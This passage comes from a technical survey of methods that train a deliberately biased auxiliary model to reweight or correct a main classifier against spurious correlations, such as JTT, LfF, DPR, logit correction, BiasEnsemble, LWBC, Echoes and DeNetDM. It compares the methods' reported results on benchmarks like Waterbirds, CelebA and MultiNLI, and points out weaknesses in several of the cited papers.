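JTT closed 75% of the gap between ERM and Group DRO on Waterbirds but only 48% on MultiNLI, where it also lowered average accuracy by almost 4 points.

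The error sets help explain the difference. On Waterbirds, the worst group (waterbirds on land) made up 1.2% of the training data but 19.1% of the error set, which included 87.5% of the group's images. On MultiNLI, the worst group's share rose only from 1.0% to 2.2%, so upweighting the error set did little to single out that group.

Even on Waterbirds, more than half of the error set was bias-aligned, judging from the published rates and group sizes. These imply that the set held about 260 images: 49 waterbirds on land, 69 landbirds on water, 136 waterbirds on water and a few landbirds on land. Upweighting the set 100-fold raises the bias-conflicting share of the total weight from 5% to about 39%, and the waterbird share from 23% to about 64%.

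JTT benefits from these apparent mistakes. When Liu and colleagues removed the waterbirds on water from the error set, worst-group accuracy fell from 86.7% to 80.7%. They attribute the drop to waterbirds being rare in the training data, an imbalance that upweighting also offsets. Replacing each image in the error set with a random one from the same group still gave 86%, so the particular images hardly mattered.

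Keeping the error set fixed did matter. In one variant, Liu and colleagues regularly replaced it with the second model's current errors. Worst-group accuracy was 88.6% with an update every 50 epochs, but only 72.1% with one every 20 epochs and 77.1% with one every 10. The researchers see this as a likely reason for the weaker results of CVaR DRO, which continually shifts weight to the examples with the highest current loss. Its worst-group accuracy was 75.9% on Waterbirds and 68.0% on MultiNLI.

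Kumar (2026), in *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence*, proposes a way to find the conflicting examples without stopping the first model early. A fully trained network classifies nearly all training images correctly, but it may have memorized the conflicting ones, which would make its predictions for them more fragile. Kumar blurs every training image and flags those whose predicted class changes. On Waterbirds, this flagged about 70% of the conflicting images and 6% of the aligned ones. Kumar then retrained the network, sampling flagged and unflagged images of each class equally often. Worst-group accuracy rose from 57.3% to 80.8%, compared with 85.8% when the true groups determined the sampling. The evidence is a single run on one dataset, with no direct comparison to JTT.

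### Weights from probabilities and gradients

An error set treats a narrow miss and a confident mistake alike. Three other methods use finer information from the biased model. All three train this model with GCE, the loss that LfF uses, and then compute the weights once. Below, $p_B$ is the probability that the biased model assigns to the true label.

| Method | Weight or sampling probability |
|---|---|
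| Loss weighting (LW) | $\min(1/p_B,\ \gamma)$ |
| Disagreement probability based resampling (DPR) | proportional to $1 - p_B$ |
| Per-sample gradient-based debiasing (PGD) | proportional to $\lVert \nabla_{\theta}\, \mathrm{CE}_B \rVert$ |

*Revisiting the Dataset Bias Problem from a Statistical Perspective* proposes LW, which applies the ideal weight directly but caps it at $\gamma$, because $1/p_B$ becomes very large as $p_B$ approaches zero. All examples start with equal weights, which gradually move to their final values, because otherwise the aligned examples would have tiny weights from the start and the network would learn little from most of the data. Sampling examples in proportion to the same weights is equivalent in theory but often worked less well, probably because it repeats the same few images and leaves out many others.

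Han, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations via Disagreement Probability*, derive DPR from a different goal, which is to minimize whichever is larger, the average loss on the aligned examples or the average loss on the conflicting ones. As long as the conflicting examples have the higher loss, only their loss counts, so each example should be sampled in proportion to its probability of being conflicting. DPR estimates this as $1 - p_B$, the probability that the biased model's prediction differs from the label. The debiased model starts as a copy of the biased one, which ensures that the conflicting examples have the higher loss at first, but nothing guarantees that they will throughout training.

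*Don't Take the Easy Way Out* (Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer, 2019) had already used $1 - p_B$ as a loss weight in a baseline for its proposed methods.

Ahn, Kim and Yun (2022) propose PGD in *Mitigating Dataset Bias by Using Per-Sample Gradient*. PGD samples each example in proportion to the length of its gradient, which measures how strongly the example would change the biased model's parameters. They argue that gradients contain more information than losses or predictions, and offer a theoretical justification based on Fisher information, a measure of how precisely the data determine a model's parameters. To save computation, they use only the gradient of the network's final layer.

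This shortcut makes PGD much more similar to DPR than the two descriptions suggest. The final layer's gradient for an example is the product of two vectors: the error in the predicted probabilities and the features $h$ that the layer receives as input. With two classes, its length is

$$\sqrt{2}\,(1 - p_B)\,\lVert h \rVert,$$

ignoring the layer's constant terms. PGD's sampling probability is therefore that of DPR (without its temperature adjustment, described below) multiplied by the length of the feature vector.

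LW and DPR also agree under ideal conditions. The next table shows the ratio of a conflicting example's weight to an aligned example's weight under each rule, for two classes and 99% aligned data. The ideal ratio is 99.

| Biased model | $p_B$, aligned | $p_B$, conflicting | Ratio under LW, no upper limit | Ratio under DPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs the true frequencies | 0.99 | 0.01 | 99 | 99 |
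| Too confident on aligned examples | 0.9999 | 0.01 | 100 | 9,900 |
| Too confident on conflicting examples | 0.99 | 0.0001 | 9,900 | 100 |
| Has partly learned the conflicting examples | 0.99 | 0.5 | 2 | 50 |

LW is sensitive to very small probabilities on conflicting examples, which is why it has an upper limit. DPR is sensitive to probabilities very close to 1 on aligned examples. In the last row, where the biased model has partly learned the target, LW loses almost all its effect, while DPR keeps about half the ideal ratio.

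Overconfidence is a particular risk with GCE. If a model that responds only to $b$ fully minimized this loss, its probabilities would be proportional to $p(y \mid b)^{1/(1-q)}$ rather than $p(y \mid b)$. With $q = 0.7$ and 99% aligned data, the model would make the shortcut's class about 4.5 million times as probable as the other class, instead of 99 times. DPR can correct for this by dividing the model's scores by a number, called a temperature, before converting them to probabilities. In this idealized case, a temperature of $1/(1-q)$, or about 3.3, would restore the true frequencies. In practice, developers have to choose the temperature.

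LW also requires choosing an upper limit on the weights. On Colored MNIST with 99.5% aligned images, the LW paper recommends a limit of about 200, since 0.995/0.005 is 199, which gives the conflicting images half of the total weight. Making the ten digits and ten colours independent would require giving them nine-tenths, because only one digit in ten would then match its colour. That would take a limit of about 1,800. Even so, among limits between 50 and one million, 200 gave the best accuracy on conflicting test images. Higher weights may make the network memorize the 300 or so conflicting training images.

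### Combining outputs instead of weighting examples

A biased model can also correct a second model without reweighting examples. During training, the loss depends on the two models' joint prediction, so the second model has little reason to learn what the biased model already contributes. After training, the second model makes predictions alone.

The simplest version is a product of experts, which multiplies the two models' probabilities for each class and rescales the results so that they sum to 1:

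$$\hat{p} = \mathrm{softmax}(\log p_M + \log p_B).$$

Here $p_M$ and $p_B$ are the class probabilities from the main and biased models. This stage updates only the main model's parameters. Clark and colleagues justify the product by assuming that, within each class, the biased features of an input are independent of the rest of the input. Under that assumption, and with equally common classes, the correct prediction is the product of one prediction from the biased features and one from the rest. If the biased model supplies the first, the main model has to learn the second.

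The effect on training is easiest to see with two classes. Let $m$ and $w$ be the scores that the main and the biased model give to the correct class, where a score of zero favours neither class and a positive score favours the correct one. The gradient with respect to $m$ has size $1 - \sigma(m + w)$, where $\sigma$ turns a score into a probability.

| Biased model | Gradient if the main model is undecided ($m = 0$) | Gradient if the main model is right and confident ($m = 5$) |
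|---|---|---|
| Confident and wrong ($w = -5$) | 0.993 | 0.5 |
| Undecided ($w = 0$) | 0.5 | 0.007 |
| Confident and right ($w = 5$) | 0.007 | 0.00005 |

A weight multiplies the gradient, so its effect vanishes once the main model fits the example. In a product of experts, the main model must keep raising its score on a conflicting example well past the point where ordinary training would have stopped.

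The approach became popular in natural language inference, the task posed by MultiNLI, because biased models are easy to build there. A model given only the second sentence cannot solve the task properly, so any success must come from patterns such as negation words. Clark and colleagues used prior knowledge of such patterns to build their biased models, including one that used only measures of how many words the two sentences share.

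HANS is a test set of sentence pairs in which the second sentence contains only words from the first. An ordinary classifier tends to predict that the second sentence follows from the first, even for a pair like "the judge thanked the lawyer" and "the lawyer thanked the judge". Accuracy on HANS rose from 62.4% to 67.9% with the product of experts and to 69.2% with the simple weight $1 - p_B$. Accuracy on ordinary MultiNLI pairs fell by about 1 point with each method.

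Experiments with artificial biases showed where each approach fails. Clark and colleagues added a marker to each MultiNLI pair. The marker was related to the correct answer in the training data but random in the test data.

| Marker in training | No correction | Weight $1 - p_B$ | Product of experts | Training without the bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usually indicates the right answer | 69.4% | 75.4% | 76.3% | 78.9% |
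| Usually rules out one wrong answer | 68.1% | 70.4% | 77.3% | 78.9% |
| Reliable for some pairs, with a second cue showing which | 63.2% | 69.8% | 71.9% | 78.9% |

In the second case, the biased model assigns about 50% to the right answer for almost every pair, so the weights are nearly equal and have little effect. The product still works because it uses the probabilities of all three answers. In the third case, the product overcorrects. The main model can use the second cue to detect when the marker is unreliable, and it learns to cancel out the biased model's contribution. On test pairs with this cue, the main model gives the answer the marker indicates an average probability of 22.5%, although 33% would be correct for a random marker.

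Clark and colleagues therefore tried a version called learned-mixin, which multiplies $\log p_B$ by a learned factor for each example and can switch the biased model off by setting that factor to zero. It reached 75.8% in the third case. The gain was larger on a set of questions about pictures, where the typical answers differ between training and test. Accuracy there was 39.2% without correction, 39.9% with the product and 48.7% with learned-mixin. Adding a penalty that discourages the factor from shrinking to zero raised accuracy to 52.1%, but the researchers had to choose the penalty's strength on the test set.

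All these biased models require someone to know the bias in advance. *Learning from Others' Mistakes* (Sanh, Wolf and colleagues, 2020) removed this requirement by using a model too small to learn the task well. This weak model had 4 million parameters, the main model had 110 million, and both received the same full sentence pairs. The weak model classified 67% of MultiNLI pairs correctly, while the main model reached 84% with ordinary training.

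To see what the weak model had learned, the researchers examined 1,000 training pairs on which it was confident and wrong. It had predicted a contradiction for 46% of them, and in nearly all of these the second sentence contained a negation. For another 51%, it had predicted that the second sentence followed from the first, and in most of these the two sentences shared at least five words. The weak model had thus learned two shortcuts that other researchers had previously identified by hand.

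A product of experts with this weak model raised accuracy from 26.7% to 56.4% on the HANS pairs where word overlap is misleading. On the pairs where overlap gives the right answer, accuracy fell from 98.1% to 81.1%. The two kinds are equally common in HANS, so overall accuracy rose from 62.4% to 68.8%, about as much as in Clark and colleagues' experiments with a biased model designed for this purpose. Accuracy on ordinary MultiNLI pairs fell by 3 points. Adding the main model's own cross entropy to the loss reduced this drop to about 1 point, but accuracy on the misleading pairs was then only 41.4%.

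### A reweighting method under the name of product of experts

The term does not always mean that a method combines outputs. Mathew (2026), in *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference*, trains a biased model on the second sentence alone, but the formulas describe a weighted loss. Each example has a weight proportional to

$$\frac{1}{c^{\lambda} + \epsilon},$$

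where $c$ is the highest probability that the biased model assigns to any answer, $\lambda$ is 1.5 and $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. The two models' predictions are never multiplied.

Unlike the other weighting rules, the formula does not depend on the true label. If the biased model is 90% sure that two sentences contradict each other, the example gets the same low weight whether or not they do. The method therefore downweights the confident mistakes that LW, DPR and PGD upweight most, and mainly emphasizes examples on which the biased model is undecided.

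Mathew reports that accuracy on SNLI, an older dataset for the same task, barely changed (89.1%, compared with 89.3% for ordinary training), while agreement with the biased model's predictions fell from 49.9% to 45.0%. These results are hard to rely on. The paper gives the biased model's accuracy as 57.7% in some places and 45.8% in others, and it describes its comparison of different values of $\lambda$ as simulated. The listed weights differ by up to a factor of ten (0.27 to 2.74), but the formula allows at most a factor of 5.2 with three possible answers and $\lambda = 1.5$.

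### Logit correction

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Avoiding Spurious Correlations via Logit Correction*, a different team from the one behind JTT, returned to combining outputs, this time for images. Logits are a network's raw class scores. During training, their method adds the logarithm of a group's frequency to the main model's score for each class:

$$\text{corrected score for class } y = f_y(x) + \ln \hat{P}(y, b_x).$$

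Here $b_x$ is the estimated bias attribute of image $x$, and $\hat{P}(y, b_x)$ is the estimated share of training examples that have both this attribute and target $y$. After training, the main model uses its score $f_y(x)$ without the added term.

The team proves that, if each image has exactly one value of the bias attribute, this loss leads to the classifier with the highest unbiased accuracy. The proof resembles the derivation of the ideal weight. Training fits the corrected scores to the biased data, including its group frequencies. Removing those frequencies leaves scores suited to data in which all groups are equally common.

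With two balanced classes and 99% aligned data, the two possible corrections for an image differ by $\ln 99$, or about 4.6. A conflicting image must therefore score 4.6 points higher than in ordinary training to reach the same loss, and an aligned image can score 4.6 points lower. Liu, Zhang and colleagues consider this the main advantage over upweighting, which barely changes the final margins between classes once a network fits all its training data.

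The group frequencies come from a biased network trained with GCE. If each class is associated with one value of the bias attribute, such as one colour per digit, the network's predicted class indicates the colour. Averaging its predictions over many images for each true label gives an estimate of how common each combination of label and colour is. If several classes share an attribute value, or one class has several, a developer needs to know which classes go with which values.

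Logit correction is closely related to the product of experts. Since $\ln P(y,b) = \ln P(y \mid b) + \ln P(b)$, and the last term is the same for every class, the correction amounts to multiplying the main model's probabilities by $P(y \mid b)$, which is what an ideal biased model would output. But logit correction estimates $P(y \mid b)$ from averages over many images, so a single overconfident prediction does less harm. The full method also blends existing images into new training images to make the small groups more varied.

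### Comparing the rules on the same data

The next table gives unbiased accuracy on two synthetic datasets. Ahn and colleagues produced the figures for the first four methods, and Han and colleagues followed the same set-up for the other two. In Multi-bias MNIST, each image shows a digit with a letter, an item of clothing and a Japanese character, all coloured. The digit is the target, and each of the other seven attributes is correlated with it. The column headings give the percentage of training examples that are conflicting, which for Multi-bias MNIST applies to each attribute separately.

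| Method | Colored MNIST, 0.5% | Colored MNIST, 1% | Colored MNIST, 5% | Multi-bias MNIST, 10% | Multi-bias MNIST, 20% | Multi-bias MNIST, 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 60.9% | 79.1% | 95.1% | 25.2% | 62.1% | 87.6% |
| LfF | 91.4% | 96.9% | 98.2% | 19.2% | 65.7% | 89.9% |
| JTT | 85.8% | 95.1% | 96.6% | 25.3% | 68.0% | 85.4% |
| PGD | 96.9% | 98.4% | 98.6% | 61.4% | 89.1% | 90.8% |
| DPR | 97.5% | 98.4% | 98.6% | 62.2% | 89.1% | 94.0% |
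| Logit correction | 97.3% | 97.3% | 97.4% | 25.9% | 71.2% | 89.6% |

PGD and DPR are nearly equal in five of the six columns, as their similar formulas would suggest. Logit correction is about as good on Colored MNIST, but with seven bias attributes and a conflicting share of 10%, it is no better than ordinary training. This is probably in part because it assumes a single bias attribute with one value per class, whereas PGD and DPR assume nothing about the number of attributes.

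Comparisons between papers are much less reliable. With 0.5% conflicting images in Colored MNIST, ordinary training scored 35% in Nam and colleagues' experiments, 61% in Ahn and colleagues' and 80% in the LW paper. The papers use different colours, networks and image alterations. Ahn and colleagues randomly vary the colours of training images, and the LW paper argues that this can remove a colour bias even without the debiasing method.

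Such choices can change the ranking. On Corrupted CIFAR-10 with 5% conflicting images, PGD beat LfF by 52.4% to 50.2% in Ahn and colleagues' experiments. In the LW paper, which used milder corruptions and no random colour changes, LfF beat PGD by 70.0% to 63.6%, and LW scored 70.5%. With 1% conflicting images, LfF had the best result in that paper at 53.4%, followed by LW at 51.6% and PGD at 47.4%. So the method that follows most directly from the ideal weight did not consistently outperform the heuristic one.

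## How can the first model be made biased enough to be useful?

The methods described so far work only while the biased model fails on the bias-conflicting examples. It may stop failing on them if it learns part of the real task or memorizes the few conflicting examples.

The usual precautions only partly prevent this. Hu, Tu and Sang (2023), in *Echoes*, trained networks with the ordinary loss and with GCE for 30 epochs on CelebA and UrbanCars. With both losses, the error rate on the conflicting training images fell during training, and with the ordinary loss on CelebA it ended close to zero. JTT stops training early, but in the first few epochs the network hasn't fully learned the shortcut either, so it also misclassifies some aligned images. Aligned images are so numerous that even a low error rate among them produces many false alarms.

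### Enrichment and the luck of the starting point

Kim, Hwang and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Debiased Classifier with Biased Committee*, measure the quality of a set of weights by its enrichment. This is the conflicting examples' share of the total weight divided by their share of the data:

$$\text{enrichment} = \frac{\sum_{i \in C} w_i \,/\, \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i}{|C| \,/\, n},$$

where $C$ is the set of conflicting examples and $w_i$ the weight of example $i$. Ordinary training has an enrichment of 1.

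Suppose 20 of 1,000 training images conflict with the bias. Also suppose each image the biased model misclassifies gets a weight of 50, and every other image gets a weight of 1. The next table compares three biased models.

| Biased model | Conflicting images misclassified | Aligned images misclassified | Conflicting share of weight | Enrichment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relies mostly on the shortcut | 15 of 20 | 30 of 980 | 23.6% | 11.8 |
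| Has memorized ten more conflicting images | 5 of 20 | 30 of 980 | 9.8% | 4.9 |
| Has not fully learned the shortcut | 15 of 20 | 100 of 980 | 11.4% | 5.7 |

Training too long or stopping too soon cuts the enrichment by more than half. Its maximum is 50, reached when the conflicting images have all the weight.

Chance also affects which examples the first model gets wrong. Kim and colleagues trained biased classifiers on CelebA and measured the share of their errors that were blond men. The share varied greatly with the learning rate (the size of each training step). Even at a fixed learning rate, it varied by up to 4 percentage points with the initialization (the random values of a network's parameters before training). Classifiers with different initializations also disagreed about which blond men they got right.

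Lee, Park and colleagues (2022) argue in *Revisiting the Importance of Amplifying Bias for Debiasing* that a bias attribute such as gender consists of several visible cues, and that each network picks up only some of them. They trained five biased networks on face photographs and mapped the image regions that most influenced each one's predictions. These regions covered 98% of the lips and 5% of the eyebrows for one network, but 18% of the lips and 74% of the eyebrows for another.

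### What a fully biased model would be worth

Lee, Park and colleagues compared LfF with a version whose biased model had access to bias labels, to find out how much an imperfect biased model hurts LfF. They used Colored MNIST and BFFHQ, a set of face photographs in which the target is age and the bias attribute is gender. Most of the young people in BFFHQ are women and most of the older people are men. In both training sets, 1% of the images conflicted with the bias.

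The biased model trained with GCE was more accurate on unbiased test images than the one trained with bias labels, so it had learned something about digits or age. Its weights separated the conflicting images from the aligned ones less clearly, and the resulting debiased model was less accurate. Lee, Park and colleagues conclude that even a few conflicting examples act as noise. For a network that is learning "red means zero", a blue zero acts like a wrong label.

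A second experiment measured the effect of this noise. The researchers used their knowledge of which images conflicted with the bias to remove some images from the biased model's training data, and left the debiased model's data unchanged. This time, they trained the biased model with ordinary cross entropy. The table gives the debiased model's accuracy, including on Dogs & Cats, where the bias attribute is fur colour. The test images for BFFHQ and Dogs & Cats are all bias-conflicting.

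| Aligned images kept | Conflicting images kept | Colored MNIST | BFFHQ | Dogs & Cats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 58.48% | 62.10% | 53.10% |
| 100% | 60% | 73.87% | 73.96% | 71.00% |
| 100% | 20% | 81.58% | 79.36% | 79.22% |
| 60% | 20% | 75.75% | 75.88% | 63.86% |
| 20% | 20% | 63.21% | 69.12% | 60.78% |

Only 491 of the 55,000 images in Colored MNIST were conflicting. Removing about 200 of them from the biased model's training data raised the debiased model's accuracy by 15 points. The last two rows show that a filter must also keep enough aligned images for the biased model to learn the shortcut.

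### BiasEnsemble: filtering the biased model's training data

BiasEnsemble, the method that Lee, Park and colleagues propose, approximates this filter without bias labels:

1. Train five networks with GCE, each from a new random initialization and for only 1,000 iterations (training steps).
2. For each network, flag every training image whose correct class has a probability below 0.99.
3. Discard the images that at least three of the five networks flag.
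4. Train the biased model on the remaining images.
5. Compute LfF's weights for all images, including the discarded ones, and train the debiased model on the full dataset.

The next table shows how well the filter worked at a conflicting share of 1%, and how accurate LfF was with no filter, with one filtering network and with five. The BAR images are a new version of the action photographs, with 14 conflicting images in the training set. The test images for BAR, BFFHQ and Dogs & Cats are all conflicting.

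| Dataset | Aligned images kept | Conflicting images left | LfF | One filtering network | Five filtering networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 99.96% | 1.42% | 76.81% | 79.51% | 81.17% |
| BFFHQ | 92.22% | 24.37% | 69.24% | 71.52% | 75.08% |
| Dogs & Cats | 88.60% | 9.50% | 71.72% | 76.98% | 81.52% |
| BAR | 98.39% | 51.42% | 70.16% | 71.63% | 73.36% |

Using five networks instead of one also made the results more stable. On Dogs & Cats, the standard deviation between runs fell from 6.63 points to 1.13.

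The gain comes from the filtering, not just from having more models. Averaging the predictions of five biased models in LfF without discarding any images reduced accuracy on Colored MNIST to 66.73%. The filtering networks also need the GCE loss, since with cross entropy the accuracy on Dogs & Cats was 71.84%, no better than plain LfF. A stricter vote left only 2% of the conflicting images in BFFHQ, but it also removed over 40% of the aligned ones, and accuracy dropped to 70.00%.

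BiasEnsemble adds 5,000 iterations to a training run of 50,000. Its two main settings, the number of networks and the threshold, were the same for all datasets, and thresholds from 0.9 to 0.999 all improved on LfF. However, the reported accuracies are each run's best on the test set, which a developer could not know in advance.

A later comparison by some of the same researchers, *Improving Evaluation of Debiasing in Image Classification* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2022), is less favourable. The researchers used the same rule to choose settings and checkpoints for every method, based on validation images with bias labels. The test sets are unbiased, and the one for BFFHQ now includes aligned images.

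| Dataset | Conflicting share in training | ERM | LfF | BiasEnsemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 0.5% | 34.61% | 62.01% | 66.71% |
| Colored MNIST | 5% | 81.56% | 86.43% | 88.74% |
| Colored MNIST | 20% | 92.77% | 90.76% | 91.32% |
| BFFHQ | 0.5% | 73.46% | 73.07% | 69.61% |
| BFFHQ | 1% | 78.05% | 73.37% | 78.98% |
| BFFHQ | 5% | 89.42% | 78.55% | 79.80% |
| Waterbirds | 1% | 64.28% | 61.69% | 61.34% |
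| Waterbirds | 5% | 73.24% | 65.84% | 70.84% |

BiasEnsemble usually scored higher than LfF, but outside Colored MNIST, LfF often scored lower than ordinary training. BiasEnsemble also scored lower than ordinary training on Waterbirds at all five shares of conflicting training images, and on BFFHQ at four of five. The test scores included aligned images, which explains only part of this shortfall. With 0.5% conflicting images in BFFHQ's training data, BiasEnsemble scored 47.94% on the conflicting test images alone, compared with 48.78% for ordinary training and 52.52% for LfF.

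Kuang, Wang and colleagues (2024) report in *Rethinking Debiasing* that methods with a biased auxiliary model did badly when only a small part of the data carried the biased feature, as is common outside the benchmarks.

### LWBC: a committee of biased classifiers

Kim and colleagues' method, learning with a biased committee (LWBC), keeps its group of biased models throughout training and uses their level of agreement as the weight. It works as follows:

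1. Train a network on the images by self-supervised learning, which uses no class labels, and freeze it. The classifiers in the later steps are small two-layer networks that receive its features as input.
2. Draw $m$ small random subsets of the training data and train one committee member on each.
3. Give each training image $x$ with label $y$ the weight
$$w(x) = \frac{1}{\frac{1}{m}\sum_{l=1}^{m} \mathbb{1}[f_l(x) = y] + \alpha},$$
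where the sum counts the members $f_l$ that classify the image correctly.
4. Train the main classifier with these weights.
5. Train each member further, both on its own subset and to reproduce the main classifier's outputs on images outside it. Repeat from step 3.

With $\alpha = 0.02$, an image that every member classifies correctly has a weight of 0.98. The weight is 1.9 if half of them do and 50 if none do.

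Drawing small subsets makes memorization harder. On CelebA, the committee has 40 members, each trained on 300 images. A random subset of that size contains two or three blond men on average. Because the members see different images, their agreement also depends less on any one initialization. Step 5, known as knowledge distillation, passes what the main classifier has learned to the committee. As the main classifier learns the easier conflicting images, the committee does too, and the weight shifts to the harder ones.

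Kim and colleagues tested the components on CelebA hair colour, using the same self-supervised features throughout. The table gives worst-group accuracy and its standard deviation over three runs.

| Biased models | Training data of each | Knowledge transfer | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (ERM) | – | – | 38.5% ± 4.1 |
| One | All images | No | 64.1% ± 2.4 |
| One | Random subset | No | 72.7% ± 11.7 |
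| One | Random subset | Yes | 77.9% ± 3.1 |
| 40 | All images | No | 78.0% ± 4.3 |
| 40 | Random subsets | No | 81.3% ± 2.3 |
| 40 | Random subsets | Yes | 85.5% ± 1.4 |

Replacing one biased model with a committee of 40 raises accuracy by 14 points if each model trains on all the images. A single model trained on a random subset does better than one trained on all of them, but its results vary widely between runs. The committee largely removes this variation and also has higher enrichment than a single model.

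The frozen features matter at least as much. When Kim and colleagues replaced them with features from a network trained on the hair-colour labels, the full method reached only 61.1%, with a standard deviation of 24.4 points. On other datasets, the features account for nearly all of the improvement:

| Dataset | ERM | ERM on self-supervised features | LWBC |
|---|---|---|---|
| BAR, conflicting images | 35.32% | 60.88% | 62.03% |
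| NICO, animals in varied settings | 42.61% | 52.24% | 52.84% |
| ImageNet-A, photographs that mislead ordinary networks | 24.9% | 34.21% | 35.97% |

The committee adds less than 2 points in each case, so LWBC's large advantage over earlier methods on these datasets is mostly evidence for self-supervised learning rather than for better weights.

Self-supervised learning also adds the most computation, because it usually takes longer to converge than ordinary training. The committee adds little, since its members are small and only the main classifier makes predictions after training. But a developer must choose the number of members, the subset size, $\alpha$ and the strength of the knowledge transfer. On CelebA and BAR, Kim and colleagues chose these settings by accuracy on bias-conflicting validation images, which requires bias labels.

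### Echoes: reducing the weight of failed examples

Hu and colleagues use a single biased model and reduce the influence of the conflicting examples while it trains. They had noticed that a network can learn a shortcut from a fraction of the data. Training on only 20% of the images lowered accuracy on aligned test images from 98.4% to 94.4% for CelebA and from 92.4% to 85.2% for UrbanCars. The biased model can therefore lose some aligned examples along with the conflicting ones and still learn the shortcut.

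In Echoes, all examples start with a weight of 1. After each epoch, the algorithm halves the weight of every example that the biased model misclassifies. It skips classes with an error rate above a threshold, because the biased model has not yet learned these classes. The target model, which corresponds to the debiased model in LfF, trains at the same time with the inverse weights, rescaled so that each class has the same total weight.

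An example that the biased model has failed on five times has a weight of 1/32 in the biased model's training and 32 in the target model's, before rescaling. After ten failures, the weights are 1/1,024 and 1,024. The process reinforces itself, since an example with a small weight is hard to learn, so the biased model is likely to fail on it again. A reduced weight is never raised again, even if the biased model later gets the example right.

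Hu and colleagues tested Echoes on training sets from CelebA and UrbanCars, which each had two biases, and from BFFHQ, which had only a gender bias. The CelebA set had 8,000 images, and gender and age each matched the target label, smiling, in 95% of them. UrbanCars had a similar mixture. In BFFHQ, 1% of the images conflicted with the bias. Each table cell gives average group accuracy followed by worst-group accuracy.

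| Method | CelebA, smiling | UrbanCars | BFFHQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 76.0% / 36.0% | 60.6% / 19.2% | 74.4% / 40.4% |
| LfF | 75.0% / 35.5% | 64.0% / 35.7% | 73.5% / 30.0% |
| JTT | 77.8% / 38.7% | 69.5% / 33.3% | 76.2% / 41.2% |
| Echoes | 69.5% / 58.7% | 63.2% / 48.5% | 70.9% / 52.0% |

Echoes has by far the best worst-group accuracy, but on the face photographs its average accuracy is 3 to 8 points below that of the other methods. Hu and colleagues used the last epoch of every run, reasoning that a developer without bias labels has no way to pick a better one. This disadvantages methods that depend on stopping at the right time.

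The biased model kept failing on the conflicting training images, as intended. On conflicting test images, its accuracy was only slightly lower than that of a GCE-trained model, at 65.5% compared with 68.4% on CelebA and 45.3% compared with 49.9% on UrbanCars. So Echoes mainly prevents memorization and does much less to stop the biased model from learning the task.

Ablations support the other parts of the design. Without class rescaling, worst-group accuracy on smiling fell from 58.7% to 54.1%. Reducing weights by much more than half made the biased model ignore too many examples, while barely reducing them made the method behave like ordinary training. Echoes adds little computation to LfF's two models, only a check of the biased model's predictions after each epoch. It has three settings: the reduction factor, the error threshold (0.3 for UrbanCars and 0.5 for the face datasets) and the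 balance between the two models' losses.

### DeNetDM: separating shortcut and task by depth

The three methods above all control which examples influence the biased model. In *DeNetDM*, Vadakkeeveetil Sreelatha, Kappiyath and colleagues (2024) instead use the network's depth. They argue that deeper networks more strongly favour simple attributes, such as colour, over complex ones, such as the shape of a digit. In untrained networks with three to five layers, they found that both attributes became harder to recover from the final features as depth increased, and that this happened faster for the digit than for the colour. Their proof expands a ratio of binomial coefficients incorrectly, so only the experiments support the argument.

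Training has two stages:

1. Train a deep and a shallow branch together. Add their features and pass the sum to a shared linear classifier, which amounts to a product of experts. The deep branch tends to take over the shortcut, leaving the task to the shallow one.
2. Freeze both branches and train a third network, which will make the final predictions. It trains in a product of experts with the deep branch, so it has little reason to relearn the shortcut, and it also learns to reproduce the shallow branch's outputs.

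The third network is needed because the shallow branch may be too simple to learn the task well. On Corrupted CIFAR-10, the second stage raised accuracy from 37.47% to 43.12%.

An ablation of the first stage shows why the branches must differ in depth. The table gives each branch's accuracy on conflicting test images when 1% of the training data conflicts with the bias.

| Dataset | Depth of the two branches | First branch | Second branch |
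|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 5 and 3 layers | 1.9% ± 0.3 | 83.2% ± 1.0 |
| Colored MNIST | 5 and 5 layers | 44.9% ± 22.3 | 17.3% ± 7.9 |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | 20 and 3 layers | 3.0% ± 1.3 | 38.5% ± 1.0 |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | 20 and 20 layers | 19.5% ± 11.2 | 24.4% ± 16.9 |

When the two branches differ in depth, the deeper one is an almost perfectly biased model, but when they are equally deep, what each one learns, and whether they separate at all, depends on the initialization. It is less clear how large the difference in depth should be. In another test on Colored MNIST, the branches differed by two layers in both settings, but accuracy on conflicting images was 80.46% with three and five layers and only 69.55% with six and eight.

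The full DeNetDM method reached 85.22% on Colored MNIST with 1% conflicting images, compared with 74.01% for LfF, and 44.20% on Corrupted CIFAR-10, compared with 33.07%. The Colored MNIST figures for LfF are identical to those Nam and colleagues published in 2020, so this comparison does not retest LfF. On CivilComments, with little tuning, DeNetDM reached a worst-group accuracy of 68.3%, close to JTT's 69.3%.

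DeNetDM requires training three networks in two stages and choosing an architecture for each branch. Its developers tuned the two branches extensively on a small unbiased validation set with bias labels. They also expect the separation to become less reliable as the number of bias attributes grows.

### A biased model that never sees the real images

Three years after BiasEnsemble, *Diffusing DeBias* (Ciranni, Pastore and colleagues, 2025) still described training the biased model as an open problem. It trains that model only on synthetic images, so the model cannot memorize the real conflicting images. The synthetic images come from a diffusion model, a type of image generator, which is trained on the biased dataset and produces 1,000 images per class. Nearly all of them should be bias-aligned, because the generator mostly reproduces what is typical of a class.

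When it replaced LfF's biased model, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 91.56%, compared with a previously published 78.00% for LfF. Training the generator on BFFHQ's 19,200 images took about 14 hours on one graphics processor, even at a reduced resolution of 64 by 64 pixels. Image quality may suffer if the dataset is very small.

The paper's comparison with other methods does little to confirm the gains of LWBC and DeNetDM, since it mostly repeats published figures. On BAR, it lists the same accuracy and standard deviation for both (62.03% ± 2.76), which is probably a copying error. The DeNetDM paper reports 73.84% and 79.61% on BAR, depending on the share of conflicting images.

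## Can the biased classifier reveal which attributes it relies on?

An error-based weight marks an image as hard but does not show why. The weight is the same whether the classifier gets a waterbird wrong because of the forest behind it, a blurred picture or an incorrect label. Learning beyond Classes (LBC), which Zheng and colleagues published in 2024, tries to find the reason. It starts from an ordinary ERM classifier, measures which image attributes its accuracy depends on, and uses the result to relabel the training data.

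### From captions to a spuriousness score

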